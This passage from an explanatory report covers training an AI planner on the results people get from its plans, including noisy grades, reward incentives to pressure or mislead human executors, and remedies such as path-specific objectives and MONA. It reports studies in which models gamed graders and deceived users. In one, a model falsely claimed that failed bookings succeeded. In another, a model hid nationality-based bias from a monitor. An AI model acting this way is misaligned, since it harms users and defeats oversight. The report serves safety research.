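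Suppose 20 different plans are all worth 4, like plan B, and each gets one run. The chance that at least one of them has a strong crew in a good year is 99.7%, so the best result will almost certainly be 39. The next shop to use the plan with that result will earn 4 on average. Smith and Winkler found that this disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the best estimate is then more likely to be the best one.

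Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. In its simplest form, this moves each grade towards the average of all plans:

**adjusted grade = average + reliability × (grade − average)**

For the shops, reliability (the share of the variation that is due to the plans) was 1.4% with one run per plan and 59% with 100 crews. If a plan comes out 20 above average in a single run, the best guess is that it is about 0.3 better than average. For a plan that comes out 3 above average over 100 crews, the best guess is 1.8. Adjusting for reliability therefore reverses the order of these two plans. If the grader had tried every plan equally often, the adjustment would shrink the grades without changing their order.

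The policy-gradient update doesn't have this problem, because it averages over all plans instead of picking the best one. The problem does arise when the developer chooses something by its results, such as which of ten versions of the planner to release. Retesting the winner on new shops then gives an estimate without this problem.

### Features that travel with strong crews

When head office sends one plan mostly to strong crews, as in the earlier example, the update rewards the plan for the crews' strength. Because the planner writes text, it can learn to reproduce any feature that plans for strong crews have in common.

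This is less of a danger when the planner alone determines which plan each shop gets. The planner may give better-run shops different plans, but only based on their requests. Shops with the same request get different plans only by chance, so among them crew strength is unrelated to the plan.

The protection disappears if someone else chooses among the planner's plans. Suppose the service offers each owner one plan with an ambitious profit target and one without. Owners with strong crews choose the target 70% of the time, and owners with weak crews choose it 30% of the time. Even if the target has no effect, plans with one average 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 6 more than their steps are worth, and plans without one average 6 less. A developer who trains on the chosen plans therefore rewards the target by 12. If the target costs each shop 5, perhaps because crews rush, it still looks 7 better, so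 training leads the planner to put a target in every plan and each shop loses 5.

Training on records of plans that human consultants wrote carries the same risk, since a consultant may have known things about a crew that aren't in the records. Zhang gives two conditions for learning a decision's effects from such records. Among cases that look the same in the records, the choice must be unrelated to how well each option would have worked. Each option must also have some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. Head office violated this second condition when it sent plan A only to town shops.

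### How much random error training tolerates

Since 2025, researchers have tested these effects by training language models on grades with known errors. Most of the experiments use pass/fail grades. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a grader's quality as:

**J = share of good answers that pass − share of bad answers that pass**

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers is J times what it would be with perfect grades. Rad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that a language model learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments on Python programming matched this. When J is positive, its size mainly affects how fast the model learns, but a developer with a fixed budget may have to stop training before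 the model catches up with one trained on perfect grades.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors. Their review includes these results for random errors:

| Errors in the grades | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.0% correct, compared with 75.9% with clean grades |
| Flipped for 50% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | No learning |
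| Flipped for 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Collapse |
| Flipped for up to 15% of whole groups | Programming | Within 2 points of clean grades |
| Flipped for 10% of individual answers | Programming | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |

The collapse at 30% shows the limits of the theory, because J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds that tolerance for wrong grades depends on the model and the task. In most of its tests, models did nearly as well as with clean grades when up to 30% of the answer key was wrong. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even when 70% was wrong. At 50%, however, Qwen models did worse on problems about networks, and Llama models did worse in mathematics.

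The most striking claims that models tolerate wrong grades were partly mistaken. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After removing those answers, they found that a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on a correct key, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

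The remaining wrong answers in the key were mistakes made by a copy of the same model, so training rewarded errors the model was already prone to. This probably did more harm than random flips would have. Five algorithms meant to improve training, including one designed to correct for noise, did not noticeably help when half the key was wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 tasks from a collection of database-query tasks and found mistakes in 372 (62%). Training on the original tasks gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

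A model can improve even when its grades contain no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain mostly disappeared on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse. Possible explanations include side effects of the training algorithm and earlier exposure to the test questions.

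Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the starting model matters too. They took two versions of the same model, one from slightly later in its original training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but selecting the best of 16 runs can overstate the gain through the optimizer's curse.

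A planner can therefore improve during training without learning anything from its grades. To check, the developer can train a second copy on the same plans with their grades shuffled. Only the difference between the two copies is evidence that the grades helped.

### Errors that a model learns to trigger

Errors that depend on what the model writes can do far more damage than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on long sums with decimals in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. After training with correct grades, the model OLMo3-7B solved 85.6% of them. When the grader also passed any answer containing "python", the model ended up solving 0.6%. It had learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations and reached 64.3%.

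The damage depended largely on how often the model already wrote the rewarded phrase before training, and on whether answers with the phrase tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases caused collapse when they went with worse answers, and made progress stop early when they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually disappeared before they did any harm.

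The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the results. In one test, the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, whether too high or too low. Accepting near misses on only one side let fewer wrong answers through at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Wrongly failing good answers did less harm. When the grader failed every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. Similarly, if a grader undervalues long plans, a planner might get around it by writing short ones. But if the grader fails every plan for a certain kind of shop, the planner can learn nothing about those shops.

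When progress had stopped early, using a correct grader on one training step in ten was mostly enough to fix the problem. Preventing collapse required a correct grader on every second step, and even then, in most cases, the model kept using the rewarded phrase alongside correct reasoning.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it occurs. In one case they describe, an AI grader tended to pass answers with certain openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, incomplete tests passed some faulty programs, but the model did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests, and its performance on new problems did not suffer.

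### From mathematics and code to human projects

The arguments about luck, imitating winners and picking the highest grade are mathematical, so they apply as much to a plan for relaunching a shop as to an arithmetic problem.

The tolerance figures are much harder to apply to planners. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used Qwen models, mostly on mathematical tasks. They found no training studies of grading errors in long tasks that AI agents carry out, let alone in projects that people carry out. The forecasting and gene experiments come closer, because their grades came from real and partly random events. But those models only predicted outcomes, and they had thousands of outcomes to learn from.

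The theories behind these results also tend to assume that errors are independent, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out. But a bad year affects every shop at once. If it hurts bold plans more than cautious ones, every group that year pushes the planner toward caution, and using larger groups doesn't help.

The shop example shows how noisy the grades of human projects can be. Suppose the grader turns profits into pass/fail grades, with a pass mark halfway between the averages of plans A and B. If luck followed a bell curve with the same spread as before, about 55% of plan A's runs would pass, and 45% of plan B's. J is then about 0.1, the same as for a perfect grader with 45% of its grades flipped. That flip rate is between the 40% that Qwen tolerated and the 50% at which it learned nothing. Pass/fail grades also discard information, so the grader would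 need about 217 runs of each plan to detect the difference, compared with 139 when using the profits themselves.

The number of grades differs even more. Each of Egashira and colleagues' training runs used about 128,000 graded answers. A chain that relaunched 200 shops a year would need about 640 years to produce that many grades.

With so few grades, a planner is slow to learn both real improvements and a grader's mistakes, but it learns large mistakes sooner than small improvements. In the earlier example, the ambitious target appeared to add 12, and detecting a gap that large takes about 35 runs of each kind of plan. Detecting that plan A's steps are worth 6 more than plan B's takes 139 runs of each. A planner that trains on such grades is therefore likely to start adding ambitious targets before it learns to write better steps.

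## Checking whether grades reward plans that manage their executors

The ambitious target in that example did not improve the crews' work. It looked good because strong crews chose it, and a developer could remove this false effect by assigning plans at random. Other passages in a plan do change how people work. If such a passage raises profit, random assignment will confirm it, and training will correctly reinforce the passage. Whether the developer should want that depends on how the passage changes people's work.

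### Fitting a plan to people and managing people

The same part of a plan can serve executor fitting, which helps people carry out the plan, or executor management, which steers them:

| Part of the plan | As fitting | As management |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The supplier's name and the order date, so that nobody has to guess | Suggestions that look like orders from head office |
| Checkpoint | A date on which the crew compares sales with the forecast and reconsiders | A weekly report on who has fallen behind |
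| Deadline | The day the supplier's discount ends | An invented day, to make the crew hurry |
| Option to stop | A note that the shop can cancel the refit until June | No such note, because crews that know this sometimes cancel |
| Reassurance | Past records of sales dipping during a refit and recovering | The same promise without any records |

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the passage would still work if the crew knew why it was there. If the order date is 3 March because the discount ends then, a crew that learns the reason will still want to order by that date, but a crew that learns the date is invented won't. This test doesn't detect pressure that works openly. Crew members who have to report slow colleagues may understand why the rule exists and still hurry because of it. For those cases, it helps to ask whether people can depart from the plan for a good reason without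 being penalized.

Honest encouragement is harder to classify. It counts as management here because it raises effort without changing the steps, although few people would object to a truthful paragraph on why the relaunch matters. A developer should still want to know how much of the result comes from encouragement, because the yearly profit doesn't account for the burden of extra effort on the crew. If a plan raises profit by 10 because three people work unpaid evenings, the grade counts the full 10 and deducts nothing for their time.

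The packing experiment at Alibaba is a fairly clear case of fitting. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the workers knew better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the software ignored that some items fold or compress, so workers could use a smaller box. In other cases, workers were unable or unwilling to pack exactly as instructed.

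Sun and colleagues' new software changed its instructions for packages where it predicted that workers would switch to a larger box. Orders went at random to the old software or the new. Among the targeted packages, the switching rate fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, the 19.3% relative drop mentioned earlier. Workers could still switch boxes, and the new instructions would presumably have worked just as well if someone had explained them to the workers.

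Deadlines are more ambiguous. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that suggested completion dates at Peru's environmental enforcement agency raised the share of cases that analysts finished on time by about 4 percentage points. A date that helps an analyst organize the week counts as fitting, while one that makes the analyst rush counts as management. Either effect could raise the share of cases finished on time.

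Some advice works only as long as people don't understand it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants make forecasts with help from a company's AI and sometimes a personal one. In some rounds, the company's AI alters its advice to offset the personal AI's influence, and nobody tells the participants. A planner could do something similar by understating a budget because crews usually overspend. It is safer to count this as management, even though it adapts the plan to how crews behave, as fitting does, and may well improve results. It works by giving the crew a false belief, and a crew that knew about it would add the money back.

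### When a reward can favour control

A reward can favour plans that manage their executors only if managing them can affect the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this criterion exact. The developer draws a diagram that includes the AI system's decision and its reward, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The reward can create an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that thing and on to the reward.

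In one of their examples, a recommender earns rewards for clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system could gain by changing opinions. A planning service that earns rewards for profit is in the same position:

**plan → crew's effort, beliefs and choices → profit → reward**

The definition behind the criterion uses a comparison like the earlier one with execution held fixed. Take the plan with the highest average reward, keep its steps, and suppose that the crew behaves as it would have under some other plan. There is an incentive to control the crew's behaviour if the average reward changes. In the earlier notation, where X(p) is the manner of execution that plan p brings about:

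**average of Y(best plan, X(other plan)) ≠ average of Y(best plan, X(best plan))**

If several plans tie for best, this has to be true of each of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal when there is no chain of arrows, which rules the incentive out. When there is a chain, the averages differ for some possible numbers, though not necessarily for the real ones, so the incentive is possible but not certain.

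Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't help judge how strong an incentive is. It also can't distinguish fitting a plan to its executors from managing them, since clear wording and an invented deadline both affect the profit through what the crew does.

The developer also has to draw the right diagram. If the crew fills in the fidelity record and the grader uses that record to adjust the grade, the plan has a second route to the grade through the crew. Having a supervisor judge plans before anyone carries them out removes the routes through the crew but creates one through the supervisor, because the planner could then gain by steering the supervisor's beliefs.

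A plan can affect people even when no reward depends on the effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out that removing an incentive is enough only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such cases to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. A crew's political views may be similarly hard to change by accident, but its morale may be easier to damage, because a plan can easily humiliate people unintentionally.

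An incentive in this sense is a fact about the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns a system's reasons for choosing its behaviour. A planner can invent a deadline because plans with invented deadlines scored well, even if the planner does not represent the crew as something to control.

### Plan M, and what noise adds

The calculations below use invented plans. They show which plans the grades would favour, and any claim about what a trained planner would write is an inference from that.

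Suppose plan M has plan B's steps, worth 4, plus instructions that make the crew work harder, worth another 10. M averages 14, while plan A averages 10. If the crew worked only as hard as it does under plan B, M would be worth 4, so the reward creates an incentive to control the crew's effort. This incentive doesn't depend on noise, because M would still beat A by 4 if every shop had an average crew and average demand.

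Noise affects which improvement the planner finds first. A developer who starts with plan B can improve it in two ways:

| Change to plan B | Gain | Runs of each version needed | With demand's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's steps | 6 | 139 | 50 |
| Plan M's instructions | 10 | 50 | 18 |

As before, the run counts are the number needed for the gain to be twice its standard error. With unlimited runs, a planner could learn both changes and write plans with A's steps and M's instructions, which would average 20 if the two gains add up. With 60 runs of each version, it would probably learn the instructions but could easily miss the better steps. Removing the effect of demand reduces both run counts in the same proportion, so the instructions would still take fewer runs to learn, but more developers could then do enough runs to find the better steps too.

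The order reverses if the instructions are worth less than the steps. Instructions worth 3 would take 556 runs of each version to detect. The largest improvement is therefore the easiest to detect in noisy results, which helps management only where people's effort matters more than the choice of steps. Effort matters more in the shop example, where a strong crew beats a weak one by 30 and plan A beats plan B by 6.

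A planner also has to write such instructions occasionally before training can reinforce them. It probably will, because language models are trained on a lot of business writing, which is full of deadlines and pep talks.

Turning profits into pass/fail grades can create another incentive, to narrow people's discretion. Suppose the grader has removed demand's effect. One plan leaves most decisions to the crew and averages 10, with a standard deviation of 15 because crews differ. Another plan scripts every move. It averages only 8, because crews can no longer use what they know, but its standard deviation is 5. If results follow a bell curve, the pass rates are:

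| | Average result | Pass rate with a pass mark of 0 | Pass rate with a pass mark of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew decides | 10 | 75% | 37% |
| Scripted plan | 8 | 95% | 8% |

Training would favour the script if the pass mark were below both averages, even though the script earns less, and would favour leaving things open if the mark were above them. Removing outside noise strengthens the bias towards the script. If the grader had left demand's effect in, the pass rates at a mark of 0 would be about 66% and 65%, and the script would have almost no advantage.

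Excusing a plan for its executors' mistakes can reward plans that cause mistakes. Suppose a very demanding plan earns 16 when a crew finishes it and loses 10 when the crew gives up, and only 40% of crews finish. Its average result is 0.4. If the grader blames the other 60% of results on poor execution and leaves them out, the plan's grade is 16, well above plan A's.

Vague plans can gain too, because nobody can be sure whether a crew has correctly followed an instruction to "freshen up the window". Suppose a clear plan fails in 30 shops out of 100, and a judge blames the crew for 6 of those failures. A vague plan fails in 50 out of 100, and the judge blames the crew for 40. If the failures blamed on the crew are excluded, the clear plan succeeds in 70 of 94 shops (74%) and the vague one in 50 of 60 (83%). The danger is greatest when judges find it hard to tell whether anyone followed the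 plan. In Oota and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed only weakly about whether AI agents had followed their plans, even with the agents' complete logs.

### The nearest evidence

No published study seems to have trained a planner on the results people got from its plans and then checked whether the planner had learned to manage those people. The closest experiments each lack some part of this design.

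The closest study on the AI side is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained it on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

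One of their settings resembles an adviser whose clients carry out the advice. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or gambling, and then does it or doesn't. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, so they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but its reward did depend on what the simulated users did with the advice.

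In another setting, users talk to a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking or theft, and only some of them reward the chatbot for encouraging the behaviour. Even when these susceptible users were just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. It could recognize them by almost any clue, even favourite colour when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue.

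The usual safety tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The trained models scored about the same as before on tests of flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

In a third setting, the model tries to book something for the user and the booking system fails. The model learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it warned someone who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles can be tiring. A planner could similarly avoid a bad grade by discouraging a crew from attempting the hard part of a relaunch.

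These results are good evidence that training can teach a model to steer people in ways its developers didn't ask for, but weaker evidence about planners. The ratings came immediately, and they contained little random noise because the researchers averaged over all the ratings the simulated user might have given. A shop's profit arrives after a year and depends mostly on luck. When Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attributed this to a weak training method, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

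Other experiments tested learned steering on real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one neural network to imitate how people choose and a second to steer the imitation. In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and some choices earned a small reward. The steering network had to push them towards one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. The 157 people who played against the network picked its target 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence. In simulations, the network placed many of the non-target square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

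In a second task, people pressed a key for one symbol but not for another. The network only rearranged the order of the symbols, without access to anyone's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors with its order and 9.5 with a random one. In a third task, people decided how much money to invest with a partner that the network controlled. One version, trained to maximize its earnings, began with generous repayments and sharply reduced them once people trusted it. Another, trained to even out the players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

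Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their networks for steering, at least in the first two tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether steering emerges when the reward is for something else. The investment task is a closer test, because the first version was rewarded only for making money and learned on its own that building trust earned more. All three tasks also involved simple repeated choices, with no written plan.

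In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2025) rewarded an AI system for people's performance. Participants had to decide whether the difference between two numbers was divisible by a third number, and the system decided when to show a progress bar that created a sense of urgency. Xu and Zhang trained the system on simulated people, rewarding faster answers, and then tested it on real people. Among the 79 participants with usable data, those who got the trained system performed better than those who saw the bar at random. The system had no steps to improve and could only learn when to apply time pressure, so the study can't show whether a planner that could do both would learn to apply pressure instead of improving the steps.

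By contrast, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes an algorithm that picks a short tip for people who manage a virtual kitchen, such as which worker should do which job. It chooses the tip that would help most if people adopted it, so a tip gets no credit for being persuasive. In randomized experiments, the tips improved people's performance more than simpler kinds of advice did. As people gained experience, they also found improvements that went beyond the tip. An algorithm can evidently give people useful advice without being rewarded for managing them, at least in a game where it can calculate how much a tip would help.

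### Checks a developer can run

Nobody can say in advance whether a planner will learn to manage the people who carry out its plans, so a developer has to look for this behavior. Five checks can help, though each has gaps.

The first check is to swap the executors. If M's instructions work by exhorting a crew, then with an AI executor that does not respond to exhortation, M should do no better than plan B, and plan A should come out ahead. How well steering works often depends on who is being steered. Dezfouli and colleagues took the network that had learned to steer people and tested it on a simple learning program, which picked the target only 55% of the time. A network trained on that program got it to pick the target 73% of the time, but reached only 58% with the imitation of people.

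A drop in results after swapping executors is only a reason to look closer, because how well a plan fits also depends on who carries it out, as with the advisers that helped one AI agent much more than others. Swapping also misses anything that works on every executor. For example, an urgent tone may affect language models much as it affects people, because the models learned from human writing.

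A more direct check is to remove the passages aimed at the crew. An editor who has not seen the results replaces them with neutral text, and the developer randomly sends shops either the original plan or the edited one. Plan M would fall from 14 to 4, and 50 runs of each version would be enough to detect the drop.

The Peruvian experiment is a good model because Ferreira and Cermeño León randomized the suggested dates separately from the lists of cases. Managers drew up some analysts' lists and an algorithm drew up the rest. The algorithm's lists lowered on-time completion by 5 points, while the dates raised it by about 4. If the two effects add up, comparing the algorithm's lists with dates against the managers' lists without dates would have shown a difference of about 1 point and missed both effects.

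This check can't find steering in a plan's steps. If a plan starts by clearing out the old stock, the crew can't go back to it, and an editor who removed all the encouragement would still leave that step in. The editor may also cut something the crew needed, such as an explanation of why the order of the steps matters, and the developer would then mistake fitting for management.

The developer can also track two scores for each new version of the planner. The first is the average result when crews receive its plans. The second holds execution fixed, for example by having a frozen AI executor carry out the plans in a simulated shop. If the planner moves from plan B to plan A, both scores rise from 4 to 10. If it moves from plan B to plan M, the first score rises from 4 to 14 while the second stays at 4. The size of the gap at any one time means little because the simulated shop won't match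 real ones, but a gap that widens during training suggests that the planner is improving results by influencing how crews work.

With 100 shops per version, the gap would have to widen by about 7 before chance was an unlikely explanation, even if the simulated scores had no noise. Slow changes could go unnoticed for years. Better fitting also widens the gap, and a planner that learned to manage its executors and write better steps at the same time might raise both scores enough to hide the problem.

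Interviews can distinguish fitting from management where scores can't. Asking people what they believed is probably more useful than asking whether they felt manipulated. If the crew members think they can't cancel the refit but the contract allows cancellation until June, something in or around the plan misled them. Interviews can also reveal burdens that profit doesn't measure. For example, Xu and Zhang had participants rate their attention and anxiety after each session.

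But people can report only what they noticed. The users in the booking experiment couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they would have described the chatbot as helpful. Crews that gave up may also be the hardest to reach, and crews may not say much about pressure from head office to an interviewer who works there.

The last check is for selective targeting, which is hard to see in averages. Suppose that in 2% of shops, a passage in the plan can frighten the owner into driving a weak crew as hard as a strong one, which raises the grade by 30, and that the planner can identify these owners from their requests. The planner could learn to target them from about 12 such shops, 6 with the passage and 6 without, or 600 shops in all. Averaged over every shop, the gain is 0.6, and a developer would need about 13,900 runs of each version to detect it. Reading a random sample of plans is also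 unreliable, because if only those owners get the passage, someone who reads 50 plans has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

Paired requests work better. The developer takes real requests from the training data, changes one detail about the owner in each, and compares the plans for the original and changed versions. The detail might be a sentence such as "I usually do what experts tell me", but the favourite-colour result suggests also varying details that seem irrelevant. Some differences between plans for different owners are appropriate, so someone still has to read each pair and judge whether the difference is fitting.

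Paired requests do not detect a planner that learns who is susceptible during the interaction. Williams and colleagues tested for such learning by giving susceptible and other users identical opening messages. As the conversations continued, the model still behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others. A planning service that revises its plans every month has similar chances to learn about a crew. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the same study, argues that a model can use any information it has about particular users to exploit their individual weaknesses, and that users cannot hide the weaknesses everyone shares.

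*Attractor Inversion* proposes an automatic audit for covert steering through rewards, using small models of how people's choices change from one trial to the next. The audit was designed around tasks like Dezfouli and colleagues' choice between two squares, which produce a much longer series of recorded choices than a shop relaunch does.

A developer can test the checks by planting a few plans like M among the planner's own and seeing whether the people running the checks notice them. The checks should also stay out of the training reward. Carroll compares removing one manipulative behaviour after another to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains and the next version may be subtler. A planner trained against an editor who strips out pep talks could learn to pressure its executors through the schedule instead.

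## Designing rewards that do not pay for managing executors

Removing manipulative passages one by one leaves the incentive to write them in place, so some researchers have tried to change what the reward counts. But a reward that excludes the effects of managing executors tends to exclude something useful as well.

Plan F illustrates the drawback. Its steps are worth 5, and its clear wording adds another 8 to crews' results because nobody has to guess what to order or when, so it averages 13. Plan M, from the last section, averages 14. Its steps are worth only 4, and the other 10 comes from making crews work harder, say with invented deadlines. Plan A still averages 10 on its steps alone. Most developers would be happy to reward F but not M, yet the two plans' average profits differ by only 1.

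### Holding executors' behaviour fixed

A path-specific objective is a reward that counts only the effects of a decision that travel along chosen causal routes. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for parts of the world that they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by steering them deliberately. A crew's beliefs and morale probably qualify. Applied to the shops, the method has four steps:

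1. The developer chooses a reference plan, such as the plain version of plan B.
2. The developer estimates how each crew would behave under the reference plan.
3. The developer works out what the new plan's steps would earn if the crew behaved that way.
4. The planner receives that figure as its reward.

That figure is the quality with execution held fixed, defined earlier. For the three plans it comes to:

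| Plan | Value of the steps | Effect through the crew | Average profit | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 5 | +8 | 13 | 5 |
| M | 4 | +10 | 14 | 4 |

Plan M drops to last place, as intended. But F loses its 8 for the same reason M loses its 10, so training would now favour A over F, even though F earns each shop 3 more.

The reward also does not penalize plans for being too hard to carry out. The demanding plan in the last section earned 16 when a crew finished it but averaged only 0.4, because most crews gave up. If every crew would finish the reference plan, the demanding plan scores 16 and beats plan A. One repair is to reward each plan with the lower of its path-specific score and its average profit, which gives the demanding plan 0.4 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. This still gives F no credit for its wording. Noise in either figure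 also makes the lower of the two smaller on average, which would put plans with noisier results at a disadvantage.

For the second step, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three estimates. The most principled is to simulate how people would behave under a trusted default. A cruder one is a rule about how their behaviour normally changes over time, and the crudest is to assume their behaviour stays as it was at the start. The estimate must not depend on the plan the developer is grading. If the grader measured a crew's effort in March, after the plan arrived, and treated that as the crew's normal effort, plan M would regain its 10.

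Their simplest test is a small game in which a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and gets 10. A program with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path and gets 1. If one of its random moves happens to put the person in the river, it takes the short path. So the method still lets a program adapt to people. A planner could write an ambitious plan for a crew that was already keen, but it would get no reward for making the crew keen.

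### Why an experiment is not enough

In a one-step task, a developer can sometimes measure the path-specific reward directly. Suppose crews either work hard, which adds 15, or don't, which subtracts 15. Half of them work hard under the reference plan, and five in six do under plan M. Plan M earns 19 with hard-working crews and −11 with the others, so it averages 14 with its own mix of crews and 4 with the reference plan's mix. The developer can observe all of these numbers, but the calculation will be wrong if something else, such as a good manager, affects both how hard a crew works and what the shop earns.

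This reward is harder to calculate for longer plans. Suppose a new shop window brings in more customers in the first month. Their spending is an effect of the plan's steps and should count. The customers also cheer up the crew, who work harder in the second month, and the effect of that extra work should not count. To calculate the reward, the developer needs to know what the shop would take in the second month if the window had drawn a crowd but the crew behaved as if it hadn't. The developer can't observe this, because the same shop can't both have the crowd and not have it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that such effects generally cannot be identified by experiment beyond a single step.

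The developer therefore needs a model of how the shop and the crew work. This is straightforward in a simulation, where the developer can set the crew's behaviour at every step. For real shops, the reward's accuracy depends on the model's. If the model attributes part of the effect of pressure to the plan's steps, some of the incentive to apply pressure returns. Plan M would score higher than plan A only if the model misattributed more than 60% of the effect. But a planner that has already learned plan A's steps could gain by adding invented deadlines if the model credited even 5% of the deadlines' effect to the steps.

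### Removing an incentive is not preventing an effect

Farquhar and colleagues tested their warning about accidental influence on a simulated recommender system whose users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Ordinary training gradually made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed this change but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even recommendations chosen at random changed users' tastes somewhat.

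A path-specific reward therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the planner for frightening a crew. A planner that already writes in a bullying style may well keep doing so. The developer still needs the checks in the last section, and perhaps a direct penalty for the worst wording.

The recommender test also suggests how to restore credit for fitting. Farquhar and colleagues held users' preferences fixed but let their loyalty vary, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. A developer could similarly let a crew's understanding of the plan vary while holding fixed its fears and its beliefs about deadlines. Plan F would then score 13, A would score 10 and M would stay at 4. This ranking looks right, but the method requires measuring understanding separately from effort, for example by asking crews what the plan tells them to do before they start. Farquhar and colleagues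 admit that psychological states are hard to observe and that deciding which ones are off limits is an ethical choice.

Little testing has gone beyond such toy problems. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games and compared them with shielding, which replaces any unsafe strategy with a safe reference strategy. For plans, shielding would mean sending the shop a standard plan whenever a monitor flagged the planner's own. This would work only for manipulation that the monitor can detect.

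### Judging each step before its results

A different approach keeps results after a step out of that step's reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call theirs "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with:

**reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's judgement of the step's future value**

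The overseer, a person or another AI system, has to judge each step without seeing what it led to. The AI system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways whose value the overseer can recognize.

Suppose a planning service writes a plan in January and revises it in May. Ordinary training would credit the January plan with December's profit, including any gain that came from making the crew afraid to question the May revision. Under MONA, the January plan gets credit only for what the overseer thinks of it. If the service writes only one plan, all the profit comes afterwards, so the reward is just the overseer's judgement of that plan.

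The MONA experiment closest to planning has a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, process invented loan applications. It first summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. By design, the "correct" decision always matches nationality and matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most:

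**0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4**

The model given ordinary training scored well above this. It never mentioned nationality and almost never triggered a monitor that looked for it, but it learned to describe the same finances warmly for some nationalities and coldly for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Both models had the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the summary also received credit for the later decision.

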